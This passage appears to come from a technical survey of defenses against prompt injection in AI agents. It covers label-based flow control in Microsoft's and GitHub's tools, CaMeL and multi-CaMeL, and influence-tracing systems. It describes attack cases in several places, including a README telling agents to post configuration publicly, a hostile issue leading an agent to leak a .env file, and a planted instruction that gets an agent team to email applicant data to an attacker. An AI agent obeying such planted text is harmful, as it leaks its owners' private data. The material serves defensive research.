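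Agent Framework's standard labels are too coarse to catch the leak because they don't record whose data is private. Microsoft documents three confidentiality levels: public, private and user identity, which covers personal details and credentials. If the developer labels both emails private, the reply is also private, and a mail tool that accepts private data will send it to Marco.

GitHub's server has a similar limit. It labels restricted data only as "private" and relies on the client to look up who may read it when the data is about to leave. If a client has combined data from two private repositories and kept only that label, it can't determine whether someone who can read one repository may also read the other.

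### When a message may reach new readers

Microsoft also published a sample policy for sending messages to a Teams channel. Let R be the people who may read the message's content, and M the members of the channel. The policy engine gets M by querying the Teams server.

| Context | Channel members | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Anyone | Allow |
| Untrusted | M ⊆ R, so everyone may already read the content | Allow |
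| Untrusted | Someone in M is not in R | Ask the user |

This is FIDES's rule for tools that send data out, except that the policy engine asks the user when neither condition holds. Microsoft calls it robust declassification, because an injection alone can't trigger the release. An injection can still make the policy engine ask the user, who then has to notice that something is wrong.

Microsoft's sample request, made in an untrusted context, is a product-launch message that only two people may read. If the channel has a third member, the policy engine finds that person by subtracting the permitted readers (R) from the channel's members (M), then asks the user about them. The check depends on a complete member list, because the engine would allow the message if the server left the third member out. Someone who joins the channel later may also be able to read the message.

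The policy would not catch the leak to Marco if the company treated mail between colleagues as trusted. Alex's context would still be trusted, so the first row would let Priya's figures through, like the owner's private note in the FIDES mailbox example. To get the approval request that Microsoft describes, the company would have to label internal mail untrusted or apply the reader check in trusted contexts too.

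Agent Framework's example is stricter in this respect. Its tool for posting public comments accepts only public data, even when the context is trusted. An owner who wants to publish something from a private file has to approve it.

### Who could have written a private file

The rules for GitHub's server are public, in a small software package that its developers document in pkg.go.dev's *ifc*. These are some of the labels it assigns:

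| What the agent reads | From a public repository | From a private repository |
|---|---|---|
| Files and commits | Untrusted, public | Trusted, private |
| Issues | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, private |
| Logs of automated runs | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, private |
| Published releases | Trusted, public | Trusted, private |
| Security alerts | Untrusted, private | Untrusted, private |

The server labels security alerts as private even when the repository is public, because GitHub shows them only to people with a security role. It labels files in a public repository as untrusted, even after they are merged, because a stranger may have contributed them. GitHub Agentic Workflows, by contrast, give merged code their highest integrity level.

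Microsoft's post says that issues in private repositories count as trusted. GitHub's code treats them as untrusted, which is the better choice because many companies copy customer complaints into a private issue tracker, and copying the text doesn't make it any safer.

The same argument applies to files, but GitHub labels files in private repositories as trusted because only collaborators can add them. A collaborator may still add text that someone else wrote. Suppose a colleague copies an outside library into a private repository, and its README contains an instruction for any coding agent to post the project's configuration in a public issue. Alex then asks the agent to update the library. The README is labeled trusted and private, so the context stays trusted. Microsoft's rule blocks public posts only from contexts that are both untrusted and private, so it allows the agent to post the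 configuration.

GitHub could also label private files untrusted. Agents working on private code would then need approval before posting anything publicly. This would probably be a minor inconvenience for most companies, since they seldom want an agent to publish something right after reading their private code. Releases have the same weakness on a smaller scale, because GitHub can generate release notes from the titles of merged pull requests, and strangers write some of those titles.

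### Mistakes in the labelling code

Even people who know the theory can get a label backwards. In May, GitHub developer gokhanarkan proposed a label for searches that return issues from several repositories (*Add ifc label for search_issues tool*, 2026). In the first version, one public result made the whole set public, so a search that matched one public and one private issue would have labelled the private text as safe for anyone to read. The tests passed because they encoded the same mistake. An automated review found three other problems but missed this one. Reviewer Joanna Krzek-Lubowiecka caught it, and the developer reversed the rule before adding the code to the server.

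*Add ifc label for get_file_contents tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026), a related change made the day before, had to handle failed lookups. To label a file, the server checks whether its repository is private. An early draft labelled the file public if that check failed. The final version returns the file with no label, which avoids labelling a private file as public but leaves the client to decide how to treat the file. The developer described the labels at this stage as "best-effort metadata, not security gating yet".

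A client that ignores a missing label fails open, as OpenClaw's heartbeat rule did. In May, Microsoft said that Agent Framework treated the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. The framework's documentation now gives the default as untrusted and public, and says that a forgotten label therefore fails closed. This is only a partial improvement, because unlabelled output is still treated as public.

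That is true of integrity, but confidentiality still fails open. In Microsoft's walk-through, an agent reads a hostile issue, opens a file of secrets called `.env` and tries to post the contents as a comment. The framework stops the comment because the file-reading tool labels its output private. If the developer forgot that label, the secrets would count as public and the comment would meet the posting tool's policy. A default of untrusted and private would prevent this, but it would block more calls while developers add the missing labels.

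GitHub's coverage has grown quickly. The package had four labelling functions in its 18 May version, documented in pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), and has at least seventeen in version 1.3.0. Agent Framework's version of FIDES is still experimental, and Microsoft documents it only for Python.

### Servers without labels

Most MCP servers are written by people who don't know about these labels, so Microsoft has released a gateway, a program that sits between client and server and adds labels to the results. To use it, someone has to describe each tool's output, write a function that labels it and choose a policy. This is manageable for a company's mail server but unlikely to happen for every server a developer tries.

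An easier method uses the hints that MCP servers can already give about their tools. A server can declare that a tool only reads data, that it may destroy something, or that it deals with an "open world" of outside parties. Microsoft suggests always allowing read-only tools that stay within a closed system. A read-only tool that reaches outside, such as a web search, could run only with public arguments, because the search terms leave the company. Destructive tools could always require approval. The client can also infer labels, treating results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that need a login as private.

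If a server gives no hints about a tool, the protocol's default is that the tool may make changes, including destructive ones, and may interact with external systems. This is safe, but a client that follows it will prompt the user about nearly every call.

A false hint is more dangerous than a missing one. A malicious server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files, which is why, under the protocol, clients should not rely on hints from servers they don't trust. Hints from honest servers can also mislead. The maintainers note that "external" may mean outside the company or outside the user's computer, depending on where the server runs. A mail server that searches only the company's own mailboxes could reasonably declare a closed world, but its results would still include mail from strangers, and a client that relied on the hint would not mark that mail as untrusted.

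Labels have the same trust problem, because a hostile server can label its own text trusted. The client should therefore accept that label only when the owner has reason to believe the server's operator, and treat everything else as untrusted.

*PrISM*, a Princeton thesis by Anderson (2026), provides some evidence that a layer between client and server can work without cooperation from either. Anderson built a proxy for MCP that tracks untrusted data and enforces a strict integrity policy. On InjecAgent, a collection of simulated injection attacks, the proxy cut the worst-case attack success rate from 67.75 to 0.13 percent. Anderson says that the agent could do less unattended as a result.

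Developers from GitHub and OpenAI have proposed making labels part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A November 2025 summary in *SEP-1862* lists labels on requests and results, separate labels for items in mixed search results, and rules for carrying sensitivity from one call to the next. The proposal was still a draft in April 2026, according to MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter*. In late November, MCP did not list it among its accepted or final proposals. Until it is accepted, each client and server pair has to agree on what the labels mean.

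### Requests that people stop reading

All these designs leave the difficult cases to the user. The user in the attack on GitHub's server already had this protection, because Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default. Invariant Labs says that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but it gives no figures, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports this as the researchers' suspicion. Similarly, the protocol's maintainers have the impression that developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. These observations are informed, but they don't establish how quickly people stop reading confirmations or how many attacks they approve.

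Microsoft mainly responds by asking the user less often, as Prudentia does. Kolluri and colleagues assumed a user who always answers correctly when they tested Prudentia, so their test can't show whether people pay more attention when they get fewer requests.

The other answer is to make approval requests more informative. In March, no MCP client showed a tool's hints in its approval requests. Microsoft wants the dialog to show where untrusted data came from, or what the agent is about to share and with whom. Its sample Teams policy identifies the new readers by account ID, a long string of letters and digits that few people would recognise as a colleague's.

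A useful approval request would show Alex that the reply to Marco contains figures from Priya's email. Copilot CLI can't show this because its single context label records only what the agent has read, not which parts went into the reply. Alex would get the same warning for a reply containing the sales figures as for one promising an answer on Monday, and might reasonably start clicking yes after a few warnings about harmless replies.

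Microsoft therefore plans finer labels, with a separate label for each field of a result and the sensitive parts hidden in variables. GitHub's developers write in the package documentation that they have held back from labelling each search result separately because a model that has read several results together can copy text from any of them into any output. A "public" label on one result could then give false assurance about a reply that also draws on a private one. Separate labels help only if the client also keeps the texts apart, as Agent Framework can with its variables. A client that shows everything to one model has to use the joined label, however detailed the original labels were.

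## CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

In CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), the model that plans the agent's actions reads only the owner's request, so it doesn't read emails like Priya's and Marco's. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published the design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

Like FIDES, CaMeL has a privileged model and a quarantined one. FIDES goes back to its planner after every step, whereas CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole job as a program before the agent reads any outside data. The program is written in a restricted form of Python because language models already write Python well, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

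An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program. It labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and anything computed from that value inherits the labels. These labels are called capabilities, although unlike Hardy's, they don't grant access by themselves. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against the tool's policy. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the owner.

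### One request as a program

In the designers' own example, the owner asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document. With simplified function names, the program might look like this:

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes, Text)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, EmailAddress)
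document = find_file(name)
send_email(to=address, subject="Your document", attachment=document)
```

The last item in each question is the type of answer the quarantined model must give. Suppose the owner, Bob and an outside consultant can all read and edit the notes, but only the owner and Bob may read the document.

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | Notes file | Owner, Bob, consultant |
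| `name` | Notes file | Owner, Bob, consultant |
| `address` | Notes file | Owner, Bob, consultant |
| `document` | Document, and the notes file through `name` | Owner, Bob |
| "Your document" | Owner's request | Anyone |

Willison's original two-model pattern would also have hidden the notes from the privileged model, but it did not label values. If the consultant had replaced Bob's address with their own, the quarantined model could have returned the false address, and the agent would have sent the document there. Willison credits the CaMeL paper with pointing out this flaw.

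With CaMeL, the result depends on the policy for `send_email`. A simple policy lets the agent write to addresses the owner trusts and makes it ask before writing to any others. A stricter policy would also require that every recipient already has permission to read the attachment.

| What the consultant adds to the notes | What it can change | Under the simple policy | Under the stricter policy |
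|---|---|---|---|
| A false address for Bob | `address` | Agent asks the owner | Agent asks the owner |
| A claim that Bob requested the salary file | `name` and `document` | Bob gets the salary file | Agent asks the owner |
| An order to forward the owner's mail | At most, a garbled answer | No mail is forwarded | No mail is forwarded |

The order to forward mail fails under any policy, because the program has no step that forwards mail and the notes can't add one. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity. If a program contains branches, an attacker may still influence which one it takes, but can't add a new one. The claim about the salary file is harder to handle, because Bob's address is genuine and the consultant influences only the choice of attachment.

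The complete program exists before the first tool call, so the owner could also inspect it and approve the job once, as Foerster and colleagues point out.

### Results on AgentDojo and after

CaMeL's designers wrote in 2025 that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. Later tests support this claim on security. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defense, ran CaMeL's released code on the whole benchmark, and none of the 629 attacks succeeded. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the competing defense completed 59. When under attack, CaMeL completed the user's task in 195 of the 629 cases.

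Part of this loss may come from the adapter the researchers had to use to connect CaMeL to the benchmark. CaMeL is also unusually dependent on documentation, because its planner has to write code that processes a tool's output before that output exists. AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't specify the output's format.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) added the missing formats and tested teams of agents on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Running CaMeL in every agent still cut the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so better planners seem to lose less.

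Most of the failures occurred because the program was already fixed when the agent learned something relevant. In some, a helper agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for different ones. The program then used the wrong data because it had no check for this.

Ma, Li and colleagues' *AutoDojo* (2026) also tests CaMeL, along with nine other defenses, using attacks that adapt to each one. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed more than any other defense did.

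### When one agent instructs another

The guarantee can fail when a CaMeL agent calls another CaMeL agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent reads a database of job applicants, another sends messages, and an orchestrator directs both. The user asked the team to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

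The first two agents to handle the data followed their programs correctly. The orchestrator then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its privileged model read the instruction as part of a trusted request. The program that model wrote also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

OpenClaw's `sessions_send` tool had a similar flaw because it stored one session's message under the `user` role in another. The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, separates each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on tool output. The receiving agent's planner can use the variables by name without reading them, and the variables keep their labels.

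The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks per model.

| Model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
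| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents used this route. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without CaMeL, so we can't tell from these results how much protection CaMeL adds to a model that resistant. Testing with new kinds of attacks would be better.

### Side channels and missed dependencies

A program can leak private information through side channels, which the labels on a tool's arguments don't capture. For example, a program might fetch a public web page once for every overdue invoice in a private list. Each request contains only the page's address, so it passes the check, but whoever runs the page can count the requests and learn how many invoices are overdue. The timing of calls can also leak information.

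A refused call can be a side channel too. If the interpreter stops a program because of a private value, an outsider may notice that the later calls never arrive. In the original CaMeL, the privileged model then tries again with a new program, and each retry may reveal more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) raised this problem. The current version of multi-CaMeL, by Peters-Gill and colleagues, avoids it by not retrying.

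Garby and colleagues also found that the interpreter misses some implicit flows, such as the one in this program:

```
urgent = False
if mentions_deadline(email):
    urgent = True
```

If the email mentions no deadline, the interpreter skips the last line. `urgent` then keeps its trusted label, although the sender determined its value by leaving out the deadline. Multi-CaMeL extends the same interpreter and has the same defect, so its rule against instructions that depend on tool output can fail in such cases.

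### Answers, requests and policies

CaMeL checks the agent's tool calls but not what the agent tells its owner. Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reviews a scientific paper. If the paper contains text praising it as the best work in its field, the agent may write an overly favorable review without making any unauthorized calls.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes scanning each answer for suspicious links, planted commands and contradictions with the task. This could catch a line from a PDF that tells the reader to forward the file to an outside address, though it would be much less likely to catch a plausible but false account number. The paper also proposes screening the owner's request. CaMeL trusts that request completely, so text pasted into it is as much of a problem as it is for FIDES.

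Someone also has to write a policy for every tool and keep it up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he struggles with access policies himself and is "deeply nervous" about leaving them to ordinary users. Qu and colleagues consider it impractical to write all these policies by hand for an agent like OpenClaw, whose users install tools from many third parties. CaMeL also assumes that each tool does only what it is described as doing, so a policy can't protect the owner from a malicious tool.

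Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without any such policies, partly because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary. Their attack results therefore measure only the protection from fixing the program in advance, and good policies could add to it.

### "Follow this recipe"

Some requests leave the steps to a document. If the owner says "follow this recipe" and links to a stranger's web page, the instructions on that page become part of what the owner wants. Qu and colleagues define instruction integrity to allow for this. Every action must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, and an explicit delegation authorizes the actions the document specifies, within the delegation's scope.

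They rate CaMeL as fully enforcing instruction integrity. But this is partly because CaMeL can't follow the recipe, since its program is finished before the agent opens the page. The privileged model could write a program that has the quarantined model choose a tool for each line of the recipe. The page's text would then determine the actions, and fixing the program in advance would protect very little.

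The difficult part is setting the scope of the delegation. An agent following a recipe might reasonably add flour to a shopping order, but not read the owner's mail. Owners rarely spell this out, and the page could mislead a model that works out the scope after reading it. It would be safer to set a list of tools and a spending limit from the request alone, then let the page influence only choices within those limits. The delegation should also cover only one version of the page, since the "constitution" Ash followed changed after Ash saved the link.

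Requests of this kind are especially risky for an agent with no defense. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much of the task the user leaves to outside content. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini, the stock attack succeeded 87.5 percent of the time when the user left the action open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. It succeeded 63.9 and 43.3 percent of the time in the two groups of tasks where the user had named the action.

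*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* handles such requests by returning them to the owner for more detail. "Install the package that prints colored output" is specific enough, though it doesn't name the package. The agent can find a candidate name in a forum post, then compare it with an expected answer from a source that the post can't influence, such as the planning model's own knowledge. This check also helps when an attacker supplies a false value of the right type, such as the consultant's false address for Bob.

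### Tasks that change along the way

A task can also require new steps even when the owner's request seems complete. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 such tasks, set in online shopping, GitHub and daily life. In each one, the agent has to change its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from outside. For example, a checkout page may have an instruction to log in first, which may require a code from the owner's mailbox.

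They count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring this kind of replanning. Costa and colleagues classed many more as data-dependent. The counts probably differ because an agent can handle some data-dependent tasks with branches written in advance.

CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison.

| Defense, with GPT-4o | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeed |
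|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

DRIFT also plans in advance, but a model checks departures from the plan and can allow them. This makes it more useful on these tasks, though its protection depends partly on the model's judgement.

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here because CaMeL never finished a task. Its usefulness score of zero is more informative, but Li and colleagues included only tasks that require replanning, so the score doesn't measure how much ordinary work CaMeL could do.

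### Planning for an unseen screen

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Such an agent doesn't know in advance which windows or notices will appear, so the planner prepares for many possibilities. At each point, the program has the quarantined model describe the screen and checks the description against an expected state before acting.

The resulting programs average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Roughly half the steps are fallbacks that don't run. With this approach, 35 of 60 tasks were completed within three attempts, up from 11. CaMeL might therefore do better on AgentDyn if its planner anticipated common obstacles such as a login page.

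CaMeL reportedly keeps up to 57 percent of an undefended agent's performance. This was measured on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without a defense, and a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, the figure was 28 percent. To benefit from repeated attempts, a user would need a reliable way to identify the successful one, and failed attempts may have side effects. Token use was modest, at 1.88 times that of the undefended agent and far below that of FIDES, because the planner runs only once per attempt.

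CaMeL did worse in the tests by *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, whose own design, SA-CUA, masks untrusted parts of the screen and lets the planner see the rest. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Luna as the planner:

| Agent | Hidden instructions: attacks that succeed | Tasks completed | Swapped values: attacks that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 38.5% | 98.5% | 38.5% | 60.3% |
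| CaMeL | 0.0% | 27.7% | 0.0% | 29.5% |
| SA-CUA | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 69.2% |

The CaMeL version often failed to extract information from the screen, and it tried to click links that weren't clickable. SA-CUA's planner can look at the trusted parts of the screen as it works, which probably explains much of its advantage. But the design protects only integrity, so the agent could still post confidential information publicly.

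The researchers also gave ten of their hardest tasks to two Claude models with Anthropic's default safeguards. Claude Opus 5 completed all ten and resisted every attack, while attacks succeeded twice against Sonnet 5. Ten tasks are too few to justify dropping the other defenses, but the results show why an owner might hesitate to give up most of an agent's usefulness for CaMeL's guarantee.

### A fixed plan or a falling label

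Alex's unanswered mail suits CaMeL well. The program can handle each email separately:

```
for mail in unanswered_mail():
    reply = ask_quarantined("Write a short reply.", mail, Text)
    send_email(to=mail.sender, body=reply)
```

The reply to Marco comes only from Marco's email, so Alex and Marco may read it and the agent can send it without approval. It can't contain Priya's sales figures, because the quarantined model didn't have her email when it wrote the reply. With a single context label, every reply needed approval. An interpreter that closed the gap Garby and colleagues found might lose some of this advantage, because the inbox determines how often the loop runs and the interpreter would have to treat the whole inbox as a source of every reply.

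A falling label works better than a fixed plan when Alex asks the agent to work through a checklist that a colleague sent for closing a project. Under the levels from the mailbox example, reading the checklist lowers the session from level 2 to level 1. The agent can still mail two colleagues and save a draft for the client, which are both steps on the checklist. If the checklist also included deleting the project's mail, the policy engine would block that step because it requires level 2. CaMeL's planner would have to write the program without knowing any of these steps.

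An agent could combine the two by running the checklist in a separate session at level 1, while a CaMeL program handles the rest of Alex's mail. The program would have to treat anything that session returns as the colleague's text.

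## Tracing which inputs shaped an action: NeuroTaint, Agent-Sentry and AGATE

Because the whole context had a single label, Alex's agent had to ask for approval even to tell Marco to expect an answer on Monday, although that reply contained none of Priya's figures.

A language model computes each new token from all the tokens before it, so any sentence in the input might have affected any word of the output. A rule that never misses an influence must therefore mark nearly everything the agent writes after reading its first outside email as untrusted. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) calls this taint explosion. Searching the output for text copied from an untrusted source is simpler, but it can miss cases where the model paraphrased the source or followed an instruction in it without repeating its words. Several research groups have therefore tried to estimate which inputs actually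 shaped an action.

### Keeping only the labels that matter

In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues proposed that an output should inherit labels only from the inputs that influenced it. Suppose an agent answers a question after retrieving ten documents, one of them private. If the private document made no real difference to the answer, the answer can stay public. In more than 85 percent of cases in an agent setting, this method did better than asking a model to predict the label of its own output.

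Finding the inputs that mattered can take a lot of computation. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *RTBAS* that a search for the smallest set of documents that gives a similar answer may have to try every combination, which is 1,024 combinations for ten documents. By their count, even an optimized version needs 16 to 64 extra model calls when there are four to six label levels.

Their own system, RTBAS (Robust Tool-Based Agent System), makes one estimate before each step:

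1. A screener picks out the parts of the history that seem relevant to the next action.
2. The software joins the labels of those parts into one label.
3. It hides everything in the history with a more restrictive label than that.
4. The model chooses its action from what remains. If the joined label doesn't satisfy the tool's policy, the software asks the owner.

For the Monday reply, the screener might pick only Marco's email. The software would then hide Priya's, so the model could not include her figures, and the reply could go out without approval.

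The third step keeps the screener's mistakes from becoming security failures. If the screener overlooks a hostile email, the model doesn't see it. If the screener picks too much, the owner gets an unnecessary request. A hostile email can still influence the screener, which reads the whole history, but only by changing the joined label. Since there are four possible labels, the email can convey at most two bits per step this way.

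Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a language model that reads the history and identifies the relevant parts. The other is a small classifier that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly an output depends on each part of the input. The classifier was only 81 percent accurate on test data. This is tolerable because a mistake only hides text, but it would be alarming if the classifier's answers set the labels directly.

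On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. It failed to track one injection because the injection was in text that the user had written, which counted as trusted. Under attack, the agent completed almost as many tasks as with no defense, but in the Slack environment without attacks it completed only 22 or 33 percent, depending on the screener. Many of those Slack tasks involve acting on text from a website, and the test skipped every call that needed confirmation, so a real owner could have let some of them finish by approving the calls. Screening raised the cost of a banking task from 1.5 cents to about 3 cents and the time from 4.4 seconds to about 9 seconds.

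In 37 further tasks involving private data, the version with the language-model screener asked for unnecessary confirmation in 8 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent for a system that asks before every call. In 11 percent, it should have asked but went ahead with the private data hidden, which can spoil the task but doesn't leak the data.

### Influence measured in bits

Štorek and colleagues at Columbia University measure how much a given passage of the input influences a model's output. They call their measure geometric information flow (GIF). A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Let U be a small random change to the passage's embeddings, with variance τ, and let Y be the next token the model writes. The flow from the passage is the mutual information I(U; Y), which is how much one learns about U by observing Y. It is zero if these changes never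 affect the output.

The exact value is impractical to compute for a large model, so the researchers replace the model with a simpler channel that behaves the same way for very small changes. The flow through that channel is

GIF = ½ Σ log₂(1 + τλᵢ),

where λᵢ is the sensitivity of the output to a change in direction i. If τ = 1 and a passage has one sensitive direction with λ = 3, the flow is ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit.

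In their example, an agent screening job applicants obeys an instruction in one CV to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The instruction contributes 82 bits to the recommendation, the employer's hiring criteria contribute 27, and the rest of the text contributes 16. A policy engine could block the recommendation because an applicant's text influenced it more than the criteria did.

The researchers proved that their measure is locally sound:

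I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0.

The last term is an error that shrinks faster than τ, so for small enough changes the measure doesn't undercount the flow. But the proof doesn't cover large changes, such as an attacker replacing a whole sentence. The formula also gives a value near zero whenever the model is almost certain of its next token, because small changes then barely affect the probabilities. An injection persuasive enough to make the model that certain would therefore have a small measured flow. The full system compares passages with one another, which may reduce this problem, but the proof doesn't cover that comparison either.

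The full system ranks the input by estimated flow and passes the result to a language model, which makes the final decision. The researchers tested it on six open-weight models and three benchmarks of injection and privacy leaks. The ranking alone found almost all the harmful flows (near-perfect recall), but recall doesn't measure how much harmless text it also ranked highly. Combined with a small judge model, the ranking matched or beat GPT-5.5 judging alone, at about an eightieth of the cost. GIF can also estimate the flows using a model up to 200 times smaller than the agent's own, which matters because the makers of closed models don't give outsiders access to the internal calculations it needs.

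### Auditing a run or blocking a call

Three systems from 2026 trace influence across a whole run of tool calls. NeuroTaint (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Ghost in the Agent*) examines the record afterwards. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) checks each consequential call before it runs. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also checks calls in advance, but on some agent platforms it can only record a problem.

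| | NeuroTaint | Agent-Sentry | AGATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a problem | Reports it after the run | Blocks the call | Denies the call or requests approval, where the platform allows it |
| Main test | 400 scenarios | 5,380 recorded runs | 12 business scenarios and 11 harmless file tasks |
| Missed | 6.5% of real flows | 3.2% of attacks | No rate measured |
| False alarms | 8% of harmless scenarios | 3.6% of harmless runs | Denials in 6 of 11 harmless tasks |
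| Added time | 0.25 seconds per execution, afterwards | 0.07 seconds per run on average | Not measured |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the test sets differ and NeuroTaint is meant to detect any flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action, harmful or not. Errors also have different consequences. A false alarm from an auditor takes up a reviewer's time, while one from a blocker can stop the owner's task. But an auditor can't reverse a harmful payment it finds after the fact.

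### NeuroTaint: evidence after the event

NeuroTaint starts with a list of sources (tools that can return outside text) and sinks (tools with consequences, such as one that sends mail). It records the agent's run as a graph of tool calls. When the agent saves a note to memory, NeuroTaint stores the note's source labels with it and restores them when a later session retrieves the note, whereas most memory systems lose them.

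For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint looks for signs of the source in the call's arguments, starting with the cheapest test:

1. It adds a random code to the source text and checks whether the code turns up in the call.
2. It measures how much wording the two texts share.
3. It compares their meanings, using a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers.
4. It repeats that comparison with short pieces of the source, because one hostile line barely changes the overall meaning of a long page.

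If all four tests fail, NeuroTaint looks for influence on the agent's decision. Suppose an email announces a policy of deleting all drafts every Friday, and the agent then deletes them. The call may contain no words from the email. NeuroTaint replaces the email with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent, so the answer is only a prediction.

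Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on their own benchmark, TaintBench, which has 200 scenarios in which outside text influences a sink and 200 in which it doesn't. The scenarios cover 20 agent frameworks, and the agent used GPT-4.1 mini. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows. In ten of the 13 misses, repeated rewording or a delay in memory had weakened the resemblance to the source. In the other three, the source had affected the agent's decision but left little trace in the call. Most of the 16 false alarms came from outputs that shared a topic with the source or stated something the model could already have known.

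Half the scenarios contained a real flow, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. If only ten of 1,000 runs contained one, the same error rates would give about nine correct alarms and 79 false ones. The measured false-alarm rate may also be too low. Cai and colleagues set a stricter similarity threshold for what they call safe-control policies, 0.95 instead of the usual 0.60. If these policies applied to the harmless scenarios, NeuroTaint had information in the test that it wouldn't have in use.

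When a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the 203 flagged cases, it dismissed all 16 false alarms but also eight of the real flows.

Cai and colleagues report that FIDES found only 108 of the real flows, missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms. These results are weak evidence of how well FIDES prevents attacks, because their baseline looks for known paths between tools, whereas the context label that Costa and colleagues describe covers every later call in the session, even one that copies nothing. The baseline also raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the 92 misses and suggests that it wasn't connected to them correctly. On InjecAgent, the two systems were almost equal.

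### Agent-Sentry: where each argument came from

Agent-Sentry learns what an agent's normal work looks like and blocks calls that depart from it. It has the agent report the source of every argument in every tool call, then builds a graph of those sources. The untrusted hop depth of an argument counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to its value. For an argument with a set of sources s,

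depth(s) = the largest d(c) among the sources c in s,

where

- d(c) = 0 if c is the user's request or a trusted tool;
- d(c) = 1 + the largest depth among c's own arguments if c is an untrusted retrieval.

Suppose the owner asks the agent to pay a plumber £200 and says that the plumber's email links to the payment details.

| Call | Argument | Source | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the mail (untrusted) | "plumber" | Owner's request | 0 |
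| 2. Open a web page (untrusted) | The link | Call 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 3. Send the payment | The account number | Call 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 3. Send the payment | £200 | Owner's request | 0 |

Sequeira and colleagues treat a depth of two or more as the sign of a "laundered" injection, one that has passed through several untrusted retrievals. But an honest plumber's web page produces the same graph as a fraudster's.

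The depth can also fall back to zero if the agent saves the account number in a draft and later reads it from there, because the value then comes from a tool that Sequeira and colleagues count as trusted. Agent-Sentry separately checks whether a value appears word for word in any untrusted text from earlier in the run. This check would catch the account number if the agent read the draft in the same run, but not in a new one.

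Hop depth is one of 17 features that a classifier uses to allow a call, block it or mark it as ambiguous. The others include the order of the tools and the share of arguments that came from the user's request. The system checks an ambiguous call against an allowlist of values from earlier legitimate runs. If the call is still ambiguous, a language model compares it with the user's request. The model takes about 1.2 seconds per use but adds little to the average time, because only 3.1 percent of decisions reach it.

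The last stage is useful when the same value can be right in one task and wrong in another. In one test environment, some users ask the agent to email Lily, but in an attack, an injection tells the agent to email her during an unrelated task. A plain allowlist must either include her address and let the attack through or exclude it and block honest requests. Agent-Sentry's judge can detect that the user in the attack never asked to email anyone.

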